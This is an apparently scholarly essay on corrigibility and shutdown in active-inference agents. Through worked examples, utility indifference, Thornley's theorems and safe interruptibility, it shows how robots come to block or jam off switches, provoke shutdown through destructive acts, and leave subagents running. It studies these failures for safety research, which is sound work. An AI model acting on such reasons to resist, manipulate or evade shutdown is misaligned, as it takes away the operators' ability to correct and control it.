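Suppose a robot can make only two observations, "working" and "off". The robot can infer its exact state from either one, so ambiguity is zero and G is just the risk. An operator is about to use the off switch. If the robot follows the plan Allow, it leaves the switch alone and ends up off with probability 0.9. If it follows Block, it gets in the operator's way and ends up off with probability 0.1. The figures for this robot follow from the definition of G and are not a published result.

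If C gives "off" a probability of 0.01 and "working" 0.99, the scores are:

G(Allow) = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99) = 4.05 − 0.23 = 3.82

G(Block) = 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.99) = 0.23 − 0.09 = 0.14

With a precision of 1, the probability of blocking is exp(−0.14) divided by the sum of exp(−0.14) and exp(−3.82), or about 97.5 percent. Changing C changes the answer:

| Probability that C gives to "off" | G for Allow | G for Block | Probability of blocking |
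|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.82 | 0.14 | 97.5% |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 1.76 | 15% |

Allow scores worse than Block by 0.8 × ln( C(working) / C(off) ). Which option scores better therefore depends only on whether C favours observing "working" or "off".

The robot in the last row usually accepts shutdown, but it isn't corrigible. Suppose its operator has no plans to use the switch, so the robot has a 10 percent chance of being switched off if it does its job. It can raise this to 90 percent by dropping parcels until the operator loses patience. The scores are the same as before, 0 for dropping parcels and 1.76 for working, so the robot will probably drop them.

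The two plans tie in the middle row because their forecasts are symmetric, not because the robot is indifferent. If the robot could tamper with the switch so that it worked exactly half the time, the forecast would match C and score 0, which beats both plans. An even C therefore makes the robot prefer not knowing whether it will be off.

### An agent that wants to be off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue that an agent like the one in the last row could be useful. They propose AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, with obstacles that keep it from shutting down until it has done some work for people. For example, its designers might lock the off button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break a code. An AI that can't break codes has to earn access by doing its job. One that learns to break codes will use the skill to turn itself off rather than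 to hurt anyone.

Soares and colleagues objected that an AI with the goal of being shut down will manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might, for example by producing disturbing pictures when someone asks for cute animals. They reply that this is a fairly safe way to fail, since the AI ends up off and its designers can try again. The designers might also make shutdown slow, so that misbehaving is a poor way to reach the goal. This reply is less reassuring for a warehouse robot that could alarm its operator by driving at people. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

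One of their worries about training also applies to active inference. An AI that is rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to care about the button instead of the shutdown, and it might disable the shutdown mechanism so that it can press the button without being shut down. A robot whose C favours the reading "off" could similarly satisfy that preference by faking the reading. The reading is also hard to define, because a robot that is off can't observe anything. "Off" therefore has to mean something like a warning signal that arrives just before the power goes off.

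### Leaving "off" out of the model

The berry picker's model has no such signal. If the warehouse robot's A and B also have no state for being off, the robot forecasts ordinary work whether it chooses Allow or Block, and the two scores differ only by the effort blocking takes. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, much as MuZero does.

The effect is the opposite if A and B include "off" and only C omits it. With a probability of 10 to the power −16 in place of zero, as in Heins's tutorial, Allow scores 32.8 and Block scores 3.4, so the robot would choose Allow about one time in six trillion. A designer could build this robot just by forgetting about shutdown when writing C.

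A robot is easy to switch off if no part of its model represents being switched off, but it also doesn't prepare for it. It might start lifting a heavy load a minute before closing time, because its model gives no chance of losing power while the load is in the air. It might also stack parcels in front of the switch if that is a convenient place for them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show how to deliberately create a similar blind spot, which they call "effective disbelief", in an agent that works for rewards. The agent may know that an event can happen, but it gets the same fixed reward whenever the event happens, so only the cases in which the event doesn't happen affect its choices. For example, if the event is a coin landing heads, the agent will bet on tails at any odds.

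An agent that ignores shutdown because its model has no state for it may not always do so. Da Costa and colleagues want agents to learn the structure of their own models, and such an agent could learn about shutdown by watching people switch off other robots. C would then need a probability for the new observation. If the program filled in a small default value, the robot would start guarding the switch it used to ignore, although nobody had decided that it should.

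### When being off ends the sum

The agent has a reason to turn itself off early if its designer adds up a plan's score only until the step where the robot goes off. A designer might reasonably do this, since the robot observes nothing after that step. Picking ten berries from the left bush gives the berry picker a total penalty of 3.62 nats, while turning itself off before the first one gives it a penalty of zero. If these were its only two plans, it would turn itself off 97 percent of the time at a precision of 1. Better berries wouldn't solve the problem, because even a step that matched C exactly and had no ambiguity would have a penalty of zero, which only ties with being off.

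Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a related result for reward maximizers in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, an idealized agent that can learn any computable environment, and a version of it that already knows its environment. In these models, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it gets no more observations and takes no more actions. They proved that a reward maximizer values this kind of death exactly as it would value entering a state that gives zero reward forever. The zero arises because the sum of rewards ends at death, so no designer has to choose it.

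Whether the agent avoids death then depends on whether its rewards are above or below zero. Martin and colleagues showed that if rewards are never negative, the agent that knows its environment avoids certain death, provided that some other action has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes any action that is certain to kill it. So lowering every reward by the same amount can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, although such a shift doesn't affect behavior in most reinforcement learning problems.

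These theorems cover rewards rather than expected free energy (G), but the same argument applies when being off ends the sum of G over time. Negative G then acts as the reward. With a finite set of observations, negative G is never above zero, so the agent never loses by stopping and usually gains.

Versions of G with novelty terms, such as the one in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, avoid this while the agent has a lot to learn about A and B. During that time a step can score below zero, which gives the agent a reason to keep going. That reason disappears once the agent has learned most of what it can, so it might work well for months and then switch itself off.

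With continuous observations, the result can even depend on the units. Ambiguity is then a differential entropy, which can be negative. Suppose a position sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one centimetre. It adds 1.42 nats to each step if the designer measures position in centimetres, and −3.19 if the designer uses metres. If risk is small, the robot would want to stop at once in the first case and run for as long as possible in the second. (This follows from the definition of differential entropy and isn't a published result.)

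None of this arises when all plans have the same length. In the grid world of *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, every plan has four moves, so no plan can score better by ending early. But if a robot might be switched off after the second move, the designer still has to decide how to score the third and fourth. One option is to treat being off as an absorbing state that produces the observation "off" at every step. If C gives that observation a probability of 0.01, ten steps add up to a penalty of 46 nats, and the robot has a much stronger reason to resist than in the one-step example. Some simulated agents discussed later have absorbing states.

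### The dark room

People often ask why living things, if they minimize surprise, don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen in it. According to *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has also made this objection, and concludes from it that perception and action aren't just about reducing surprise.

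In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), Friston answers the objection that an agent that minimizes surprise would stay in a dark room. He says that surprise depends on what a creature's model leads it to expect. The theory concerns H(s|m), the average surprise of sensations under a model m, while the objection concerns H(s), the average surprise of the sensations taken by themselves, which is low in a dark room. If a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 1 percent, each moment in the room carries 4.6 nats of surprise, and the creature leaves. A cave animal that expects darkness 99 percent of the time has only 0.01 nats of surprise there and stays.

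For agents that plan, the prior preferences, C, specify which observations the agent expects. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explains that sensations in a dark room are very predictable, but a human doesn't expect to stay in one for long, though a bat might. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the dark-room problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

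Thornton, the information theorist, illustrates the tautology objection with four camera robots at a football ground. All four minimize surprise, and each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. They differ only in how they assign probabilities to pixels. One moves around to get a sharper view of the blob and crashes into a barrier. Another does nothing, because its model treats blobs as normal. A third wanders off and finds a tartan flag, whose pattern fits its model better. The last works out that the blob is a pink elephant and flees. Friston replies that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. Even if that is so, we still wouldn't know which model a given robot has.

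A switched-off robot has no sensations, so being off seems to be an extreme case of the dark room. If the robot's model includes an observation called "off", Friston's answer to the dark-room problem applies unchanged. The surprise of being off is 4.6 nats when its probability under C is 1 percent, and 0.1 nats when it is 90 percent.

If the model has no such observation and the sum simply ends, the usual reply to the dark room problem no longer works. It explains why an agent would leave a boring place, but not why it would avoid having no observations at all. A person who expects light and noise finds a dark room surprising because they are still there to notice the dark. A robot that is off receives no observations to which its model could assign a low probability. It therefore scores zero, the best a cave animal could do in a perfectly predictable cave, even if the robot's C strongly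 favors light and noise.

Friston would probably object to this, since he says in the conversation that the longer something keeps its free energy low, the longer it exists. But an agent that adds up G until it is off isn't trying to keep G low for as long as possible. A designer could get closer to Friston's idea by averaging G over the steps the agent runs. The berry picker would then score 0.36 whether it picked one berry or ten, so it would gain nothing by stopping after the first or by continuing. Averaging therefore removes the reason to stop but doesn't give the agent a reason to survive. In the same conversation, the philosopher Clark asks what determines the interval to average over. Friston answers that minimizing free energy at every moment also minimizes the average, but this doesn't settle how many moments there should be.

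### Learning from a life spent switched on

An agent that learns C by counting its observations will come to dislike shutdown if it never records one, as in the earlier example of 10,000 uninterrupted steps. Experience also shapes what the agent expects, but misleads it in the opposite direction.

Martin and colleagues proved that each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. Only its own death could show it otherwise, and it can't learn from that. Its estimate of the probability of death on the path it takes goes to zero, however dangerous that path is. It can still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if it has always stayed away from a cliff, it has no evidence that jumping is safe.

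An active inference agent that learned both its preferences and its forecasts this way could seem perfectly willing to be switched off. Suppose a robot with 10,000 uninterrupted steps behind it learned its forecast for Allow from the same counts as its C. The two match, so Allow has a risk of zero and the robot has no reason to block. Then someone explains that the switch works nine times in ten, and that blocking reduces this to one in ten. Allow now scores 7.96 and Block 0.60, and the robot leaves the switch alone only about once in 1,600 times. Its preferences haven't changed. (This is another illustration, not a published result.)

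Recording regular shutdowns would weaken the robot's dislike of them, but a robot can't record anything while it's off. Somebody has to fill in the gap when it restarts, and the number of entries they add strongly affects whether the robot allows a shutdown. For the robot that works ten hours a day and is off for fourteen, "off" makes up 1 entry in 601 if the log has one entry for each minute of work and one for each night. A C learned from this log would lead the robot to block its switch 99 percent of the time in the Allow and Block example. If the log also has an entry for each minute of the night, "off" makes up 58 percent of the entries, and the robot would allow the shutdown 57 percent of the time.

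Preferences can also come from the agent's own habits. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* describes an agent that, while exploring, averages its world model's forecasts over the actions it might take and prefers whatever is likely on average. Suppose the robot did this with accurate forecasts for Allow and Block. If it usually blocked the switch, "working" would be the more likely outcome, so C would favour working and the robot would have a reason to keep blocking.

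Whether the habit takes hold depends on the precision. At a precision of 1, the robot drifts back to blocking half the time. At a precision of 2, a robot that starts out blocking slightly more often than not ends up blocking about 95 percent of the time, and the same happens with allowing if it starts out allowing slightly more often. So what the robot happened to do early on could determine what it prefers later.

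### Preferences that depend on the button

A designer who wants the robot to work until someone presses a button and then stop could try writing that preference into C. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* lets C change from one time step to the next, and making C depend on a button is a small extension.

Suppose that if someone presses the button, C gives all its probability to "off", and the robot always shuts down. If nobody presses it, C gives 99 percent to working normally and 1 percent to a breakdown, but the robot in fact works normally only 90 percent of the time. For now, assume that the button only selects which C applies, so G doesn't score the press itself.

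After a press, the outcome matches C exactly, so the risk is zero. Without a press, the risk is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.01), which is 0.14 nats. The robot therefore prefers to be pressed. This preference is weak for a single step. At a precision of 1, the robot would choose a certain press over no press only 54 percent of the time. Over ten steps, the gap grows to 1.44 nats, and the robot would choose the press 81 percent of the time. If the robot always takes the most probable plan, it chooses the press even for a single step.

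If shutdown is reliable, this design gives the robot no reason to prevent the press, because a press then scores zero risk and no score is better. But it gives the robot a reason to cause a press whenever its work falls short of C, as most real work would. Unreliable shutdown can reverse this preference. Suppose C gives "off" a probability of 99.9 percent after a press, but a sticky relay lets the robot go off only 90 percent of the time, and otherwise it keeps working. The press then carries a risk of 0.37 nats, and the robot would prefer to avoid it if working carries less.

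#### Scoring the press itself

The robot also observes the press, and C may include a preference about it. If C gives a press a probability of 1 percent, a press that is sure to happen adds 4.6 nats of risk. This is far more than the 0.14 nats the robot would save, so it now avoids the button. If C gives a press a high probability, the robot has a second reason to seek one.

No intermediate value for the press in C makes the robot indifferent to the button. In the example with reliable shutdown, a value of 46.4 percent gives a certain press and a certain absence of one the same score, about 0.77 nats. But a plan that leaves the press to a coin toss scores 0.07. Lower scores are better, so the robot prefers to keep the press uncertain, as in the middle row of the first table. This happens because the risk from the button is a curve with a single lowest point, and adding the scores for working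 and shutting down tilts the curve without flattening it. Whatever probability C gives the press, the robot therefore always prefers some particular probability of being pressed. To make it indifferent, the designer has to leave the press out of the score.

#### Utility indifference

With the press left out, the robot's G is a weighted average of its scores with and without someone pressing the button. If the two scores are equal, the robot has no reason to change the probability of a press. Researchers studying reward maximizers call this utility indifference and have tried to arrange it for any agent.

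In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person sitting with a finger on a detonator in case an AI turns against people. The AI would normally have a reason to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's utility in every world where the explosives go off. The designer subtracts the utility the AI expects in that case and adds the utility it would expect if they didn't go off. Armstrong proved that the AI's earlier decisions then don't depend on the probability of the explosion. The proof doesn't require understanding the rest of the AI's goals. Armstrong preferred the trigger to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant, but a shutdown button depends on someone the AI might influence.

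Soares and colleagues applied the same correction to the shutdown button. In their three-step model, the agent will not give up anything, however small, to make a press more or less likely, and it shuts down when someone presses the button.

The robot's correction adds 0.14 nats to G whenever someone presses the button. A designer could instead set the probability of "off" after a press to 86.5 percent in C, which gives a certain shutdown a risk of 0.14 nats. Either number would need constant updating. If the robot wore out and worked normally 80 percent of the time, its risk without a press would rise to 0.43 nats and it would again prefer the button to be pressed. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent, wins the lottery and then has a reason to avoid shutdown.

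Building the correction into C raises another problem because probabilities must add up to 1. If work fell short by more than 0.69 nats, C would have to give "off" a probability below 50 percent after a press. If the remaining probability went to "working", the robot would prefer to ignore the button once someone had pressed it. The designer could avoid this by giving the remaining probability to an observation that never occurs. Soares and colleagues' correction doesn't have this problem, because it adds the same amount whatever the agent does after the press.

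#### Where indifference fails

Soares and colleagues found two faults in the method that would also affect the robot. One is that the agent can gain points by having bad news trigger the button. In their example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points on average from the toss. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, which makes the unpressed case worth 10 points. The correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

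The robot could do this by wiring its button to trigger whenever it broke down. The unpressed case would then contain only normal work, with a risk of 0.01 nats instead of 0.14, and the correction would bring the pressed case down to match. This seems harmless, even useful, when the robot can trigger its own button, but Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people press the button for it.

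The other fault concerns machines that the agent builds or controls. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction equipment and could make the equipment stop when someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues proved that it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) warn in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that people might shut down the original agent while its subagents carry on, perhaps building more of their own. Carey adds that under a naive version of indifference, an agent may still bypass its button for some slight benefit, such as using the button's parts for something else.

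Soares and colleagues proved that until the indifferent agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that is sure nobody will. Both faults follow from this. The agent knows about the button, but it prepares for a press no better than the robot whose model left out "off".

*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can still secure a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's behaviour leaves people vigilant and that nothing the agent does earlier prevents it from obeying later. An agent that has already built machines nobody can stop may violate the second assumption. Thornley's theorems, covered in the comparison with reward maximization, address more generally when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button.

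Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest another way to stop an agent from manipulating an event that its rewards depend on. In their example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and it later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Because it is rewarded for these sales, it gives everybody a wristband. They fix this by making the reward depend on whether the guest *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked every guest's ID. The robot can't change what that check would have shown, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands.

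For a shutdown button, C could depend on whether the operator would have pressed it if the robot had stood still. The robot would then have no reason to provoke a press or to prevent one. But few people would switch off a robot that was standing still, so this robot would prefer to keep working however badly it behaved and however often its operator pressed the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves say that the method doesn't suit cases where people want to use the event to control what the agent actually does.

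## Whether minimizing expected free energy differs from maximizing reward

Most formal results about shutdown, including utility indifference, come from work on agents that maximize reward. They also apply to active inference agents when both kinds of agent choose the same plans, which provably happens under some conditions.

### When the two objectives pick the same plan

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, asked when an active inference agent is Bellman optimal, meaning that no other way of acting would earn it a higher expected total reward, whatever situation it is in. They assumed a finite number of states, actions and time steps, and an agent that already knows how its actions change the world and what reward each state carries. They used the version of G with preferences over states, so if the agent can see which state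 it is in, G is the KL divergence between the states it forecasts and the states it prefers.

They turn a reward function R into preferences like this:

C(s) ∝ exp( β R(s) )

The number β sets how strongly the preferences C favor states with higher reward. If success has a reward of 1 and failure has a reward of 0, the probability of success under C is 73 percent when β is 1 and 99.3 percent when β is 5. As β grows without limit, the total probability of the highest-reward states under C approaches 100 percent.

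The proof is short. With these preferences, G becomes

G(π) = − β E(R) − H( Q(s|π) ) + constant

where E(R) is the plan's expected total reward, H is the entropy of the states it is forecast to pass through, and the constant is the same for every plan. The entropy has a ceiling, because there are only so many paths through a finite set of states, but the reward term keeps growing with β. Once β is large enough, any difference in expected reward outweighs any difference in entropy, and the plan with the lowest G is one with the highest expected reward. The result also holds when the agent sees its surroundings only partly, provided that its inference is exact.

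The theorem concerns infinitely sharp preferences, but much milder ones are enough to favor jamming in the warehouse example. The robot can either accept an even chance of moving 40 parcels or none, or jam its switch and move 37. With C built from the number of parcels, jamming has the lower G whenever 17β is greater than 0.69, or β is above about 0.04. At that value, C makes 40 parcels only about five times as probable as none. So an active inference agent with fairly mild preferences can have the same reason as a reward maximizer to jam its switch. This calculation is an illustration, not a published result.

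The entropy term still matters when plans tie. Da Costa and colleagues proved that among plans with equal expected reward, the agent takes the one with the most varied future states, which they describe as keeping its options open. This is bad news for utility indifference, which works by making shutdown and continued operation tie. Suppose a designer has corrected the rewards so that every chance of shutdown is equally good. If the robot stays on, it could end up in any of 100 states, and if it goes off, it ends up in one. Entropy is highest when all 101 are equally likely, so the robot would prefer to be off about 1 percent of the time and would have a reason to interfere with a button that its operator pressed more often. A reward maximizer would have no such reason. (Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues have a proof about survival that bears on this, which comes up with the simulated agents.)

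De Vries sees a difference in where the goal comes from, since a person designs a reward function, while an active inference agent can learn its preferences. In the theorem, however, the preferences (C) are copied from a reward function that someone wrote, and the agent has no uncertainty about them.

### Planning for what might happen

The equivalence also depends on how the agent plans. The standard scheme scores sequences of actions that are fixed in advance. It weights each sequence by exp(−G), adds up the weights of all the sequences that begin with a given action, and takes the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues proved that this is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not over longer horizons, because the total includes later actions that the agent would never take once it saw the results of earlier ones.

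Sophisticated inference fixes this with backward induction. The agent first works out its best action in every state it might be in at the last step. It then moves back one step and chooses on the assumption that it will act that way later, and so on to the present. With infinitely sharp preferences, this method makes the agent Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps.

An invented example shows why this matters for an off switch. A robot that moves parcels can pick up a wedge in the morning, but it then moves one parcel fewer. In the afternoon it will see whether its operator is heading for the switch, and the chance of that is 50%. If the operator stays away, the robot can move 10 parcels. If the operator comes, it moves none unless it jams the switch with the wedge. Jamming leaves time for 4 parcels, whether or not the operator comes.

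| Plan | Expected parcels |
|---|---|
| No wedge, then work | 5 |
| Wedge, then work whatever happens | 4 |
| Wedge, then jam whatever happens | 3 |
| Wedge, then jam only if the operator comes | 6 |

When preferences are sharp, an agent that uses sophisticated inference picks up the wedge, while one that compares only fixed sequences of actions leaves it behind because it never considers the last row. Better planning helps the robot move parcels, but in this case it also leads the robot to prepare to resist shutdown.

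Designers have a good reason to want sophisticated inference, since Da Costa and colleagues expect it to do far better than the standard scheme on most tasks that involve earning reward. They add that the published version doesn't generally perform exact inference, so how close it comes to the optimum in practice depends on how accurate its approximations are.

### Aiming for a target

With softer preferences, the two objectives can favor different plans. If ambiguity is zero, expected free energy (G) is lowest when the agent's forecast matches its target, C. Suppose a plan can only succeed or fail, and C gives success a probability of 99 percent. G is then lower for a plan with a 99 percent chance of success than for one that is certain to succeed. An agent that maximized expected log preference would use the same C but leave out the information term, so it would choose the certain plan.

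| Forecast probability of success | G (lower is better) | Expected log preference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.041 | −0.240 |
| 99% | 0 | −0.056 |
| 99.9% | 0.007 | −0.015 |
| 100% | 0.010 | −0.010 |

Both agents would choose a more reliable plan over one that succeeds 95 percent of the time. But between plans that succeed 99 and 99.9 percent of the time, the active inference agent prefers the 99 percent plan, which fails ten times as often. It does so out of curiosity, because it learns more from a less certain outcome. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent gains 0.041 nats of log preference but loses 0.048 nats of information. This difference is so small that, at a precision of 1, the agent would choose the 99 percent plan only 50.2 percent of the time.

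Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, describe this difference in terms of reinforcement learning. In an ordinary decision problem, the score is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state, so replacing visits to a worse state with visits to a better one always helps. In a convex problem, the score can be a curved function of those frequencies, so it may be highest when the agent divides its time between states. They show that minimizing expected free energy is a convex problem for agents that react to what happens. Active inference is therefore a form of reinforcement learning, though not the simplest form. The entropy term also varies between versions of the theory. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* derives a rule for choosing actions that differs from expected free energy by an entropy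 term, so an agent built on that rule won't necessarily have the same target.

Ambiguity is one of two things that shrink the gap. Suppose the agent's sensor misreads success or failure 1 percent of the time. Then a plan that is certain to succeed produces the reading "success" 99 percent of the time, which already matches C, so the agent aims to succeed every time. More generally, if all the uncertainty about an observation comes from the sensor, the agent learns nothing about hidden states from it, and G is minus the expected log preference.

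Sharper preferences also weaken target matching. If success is worth one point more than failure, a β of 4.6 gives the 99 percent target in the table. Doubling β raises the target to 99.99 percent and reduces the most the agent could gain by tolerating an occasional failure from 0.010 to 0.0001 nats. A designer who wants reliable work will want sharp preferences, so target matching is weakest in the agents people are most likely to build.

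### Thornley's theorems

Target matching does have one interesting consequence for shutdown, because it breaks a premise of the most general theorem on the subject. Thornley considers an agent with three options. It can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. These actions affect only the probability of a press, and a press shuts the agent down at once. The First Theorem has six premises, stated here in terms of prospects, meaning probability distributions over possible futures:

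- **Option Set Independence.** Whether the agent prefers one prospect to another doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose at the next step in each situation that might arise, and uses those predictions to choose now.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, as long as everything else about the future is the same.
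- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Better Chances.** If, and only if, the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y. Thorstad calls this premise Monotonicity.

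Given these premises, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause one. The main step of the proof uses Better Chances. Preventing a press shifts probability from the future where the agent is off to the one where it is on, so an agent that prefers being on must prefer preventing a press to the other two options.

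An agent that matches a target can violate Better Chances. Suppose the target C gives "working" 99 percent and "off" 1 percent, and the robot can tell which state it is in. It prefers certain work to certain shutdown (G is 0.01 for work and 4.6 for shutdown), yet it prefers a 99 percent chance of working to a 99.9 percent chance. Thornley thinks Better Chances looks like a precondition for even minimally sensible action under uncertainty, and a critic could count the violation against expected free energy. A defender could reply that the agent is giving up a slightly higher chance of working in exchange for information.

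The robot also violates a second premise. With the earlier C that favoured road and rail deliveries equally, it is indifferent between a guaranteed road delivery and a guaranteed rail delivery but prefers a coin toss between them, so its preferences depend on how the probability is divided.

The theorem doesn't apply to the robot because two of the theorem's premises fail. But what the robot does with its button depends on how likely a press already is. The table gives G for each option in three situations, with the chance of a press in brackets. These figures follow from the definition of G and aren't a published result.

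| Prevent | Leave | Cause | Lowest G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 (0.1%) | 0 (1%) | 1.61 (50%) | Leave |
| 0.007 (0.1%) | 0.041 (5%) | 1.61 (50%) | Prevent |
| 0.010 (0%) | 0.007 (0.1%) | 0 (1%) | Cause |

The robot leaves the button alone only in the first row, where the chance of a press happens to equal the 1 percent in C. It blocks the button when its chance of working is below target, and tries to get the button pressed when that chance is above target. The button is meant for an operator who has decided to switch the robot off. That decision makes a press very likely, which puts the robot's chance of working far below target, so the robot blocks the button, as in the Allow and Block example.

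The first row is also less reassuring if the robot chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−G). At a precision of 1, it would tamper with the button more than half the time. It would leave the button alone 46 percent of the time and try to prevent a press 45 percent of the time. The random choice is another reason the theorem doesn't cover this robot, because Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an option it likes less than another.

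Planning further ahead removes most of the robot's small tolerance for shutdown. Suppose shutdown is permanent, the button works only at the first step, and the robot plans three steps ahead. Being switched off now means being off at all three steps, and C assigns being off a probability of only 1 percent at each step. The robot's ideal chance of shutdown then drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in a million, so it would block the button even if its operator had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing it.

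#### Indifference, and the price of tampering

The First Theorem applies only to agents that prefer one outcome to the other. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents usually will. It adds the premise of Completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long life. If it always prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long, it can be indifferent between a short life and a long one in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings, so it has some preference about being shut down in at least 30.

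Thornley is exploring agents that violate Completeness, so that they have no preference between lives of different lengths, even if one of them is slightly improved. An agent that ranks plans by G can't do this, because it has no preference between two plans only when their G is equal, and any small improvement in the G of one would create a preference.

However, it can imitate part of the idea. Thorstad describes work in which Cullen and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game last longer. They rewarded the agents for collecting coins efficiently given the game's length, and for being equally likely to end up with each possible length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. The researchers measured the second by the entropy of the game's length. An active inference agent whose C gives every length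 the same probability would maximize the same entropy, because its risk is lowest when the entropy is highest.

But the active inference agent would prefer an even split. Faced with certain shutdown, it would accept an outcome up to 0.69 nats worse to turn it into a coin toss. Thorstad objects to the approach itself, because an agent that doesn't care how long it runs will pass up chances to do much more good by running longer.

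The Third Theorem is about how much an agent will give up to tamper with its shutdown button. Suppose an agent prefers running as before to being shut down, and is patient enough that it would sometimes rather give up a little now for more later than run as before. By transitivity, it prefers that sacrifice to shutdown, so it will accept a loss now to keep the button from being pressed later. An agent that prefers shutdown will similarly accept a loss to get the button pressed, and the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up. An active inference agent that simply adds up G over its plan counts every step equally, so it is completely patient up to its planning horizon and completely impatient beyond it. Its designer could limit how much it will give up to tamper with the button by shortening the horizon, but the agent would be less useful.

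#### What a request changes

Thorstad's objection that models of shutdown leave out people's requests applies to the First Theorem. His dog wants to eat disgusting things off the street but drops them when told to. A request can change an agent's preference because it is evidence that carrying on is dangerous. When asked to shut down, many agents that would normally prefer to stay on should therefore prefer to be off, even if they don't mind tampering with shutdown buttons.

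How far this helps an active inference agent depends on the numbers in C. Suppose, again for illustration, that C gives "off" a probability of 1 percent and a disaster one in a million, with nearly all the rest on "working". Obeying a request to shut down then has a G of 4.6. Carrying on has a higher G only if the request leads the robot to put the chance of a disaster above about 38 percent. If the robot thinks the operator is merely being careful and puts the chance at 10 percent, it carries on. A designer could lower the threshold by making shutdown more probable under C, or could add a preference for doing what people ask.

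### Learning from interruptions

So far the agent has known how its switch works, but a robot that learns by experience might start with no view about being interrupted and form one from what happens to it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Because these interruptions mean that going outside often earns nothing, the robot learns to stay in, though nobody intended to teach it that.

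Their remedy is to keep interruptions out of the task the agent is learning. An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's way of choosing actions with another, such as stopping at once. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act as though no one would ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that an operator can make any agent interruptible by overriding its actions, but the overrides may change what the agent learns.

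Whether a reward-maximizing agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning rule. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether the operator then forces a different one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration and a chance of interruption that approaches certainty slowly. Sarsa, a similar rule, uses the action that actually came next, even if it was forced, so it learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. In their example, one route is worth 2 points without interruptions and another is worth 1.8. If the agent is interrupted on the first route at least half the time, that route's value falls below 1.75, and an agent that takes interruptions into account switches to the second. They fixed Sarsa by having it use the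 action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

These proofs assume that the interruption is a change to the agent's actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test in which the interruption is part of the world instead. The agent has to pass through a corridor where it has a 50 percent chance of getting stuck until the end of the episode, losing a point at every step. It earns the most reward by taking a longer path over a button that disables the interruption. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that ignored the button, so they scored safety separately, with a measure hidden from the agent. Across their four tests with hidden safety measures, the two reinforcement learning agents they tried did poorly on those measures.

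An active inference agent could fall on either side of this distinction, depending on what it records when the operator steps in. It usually learns B, its model of how states change, by counting which state follows each time it takes a given action in a given state.

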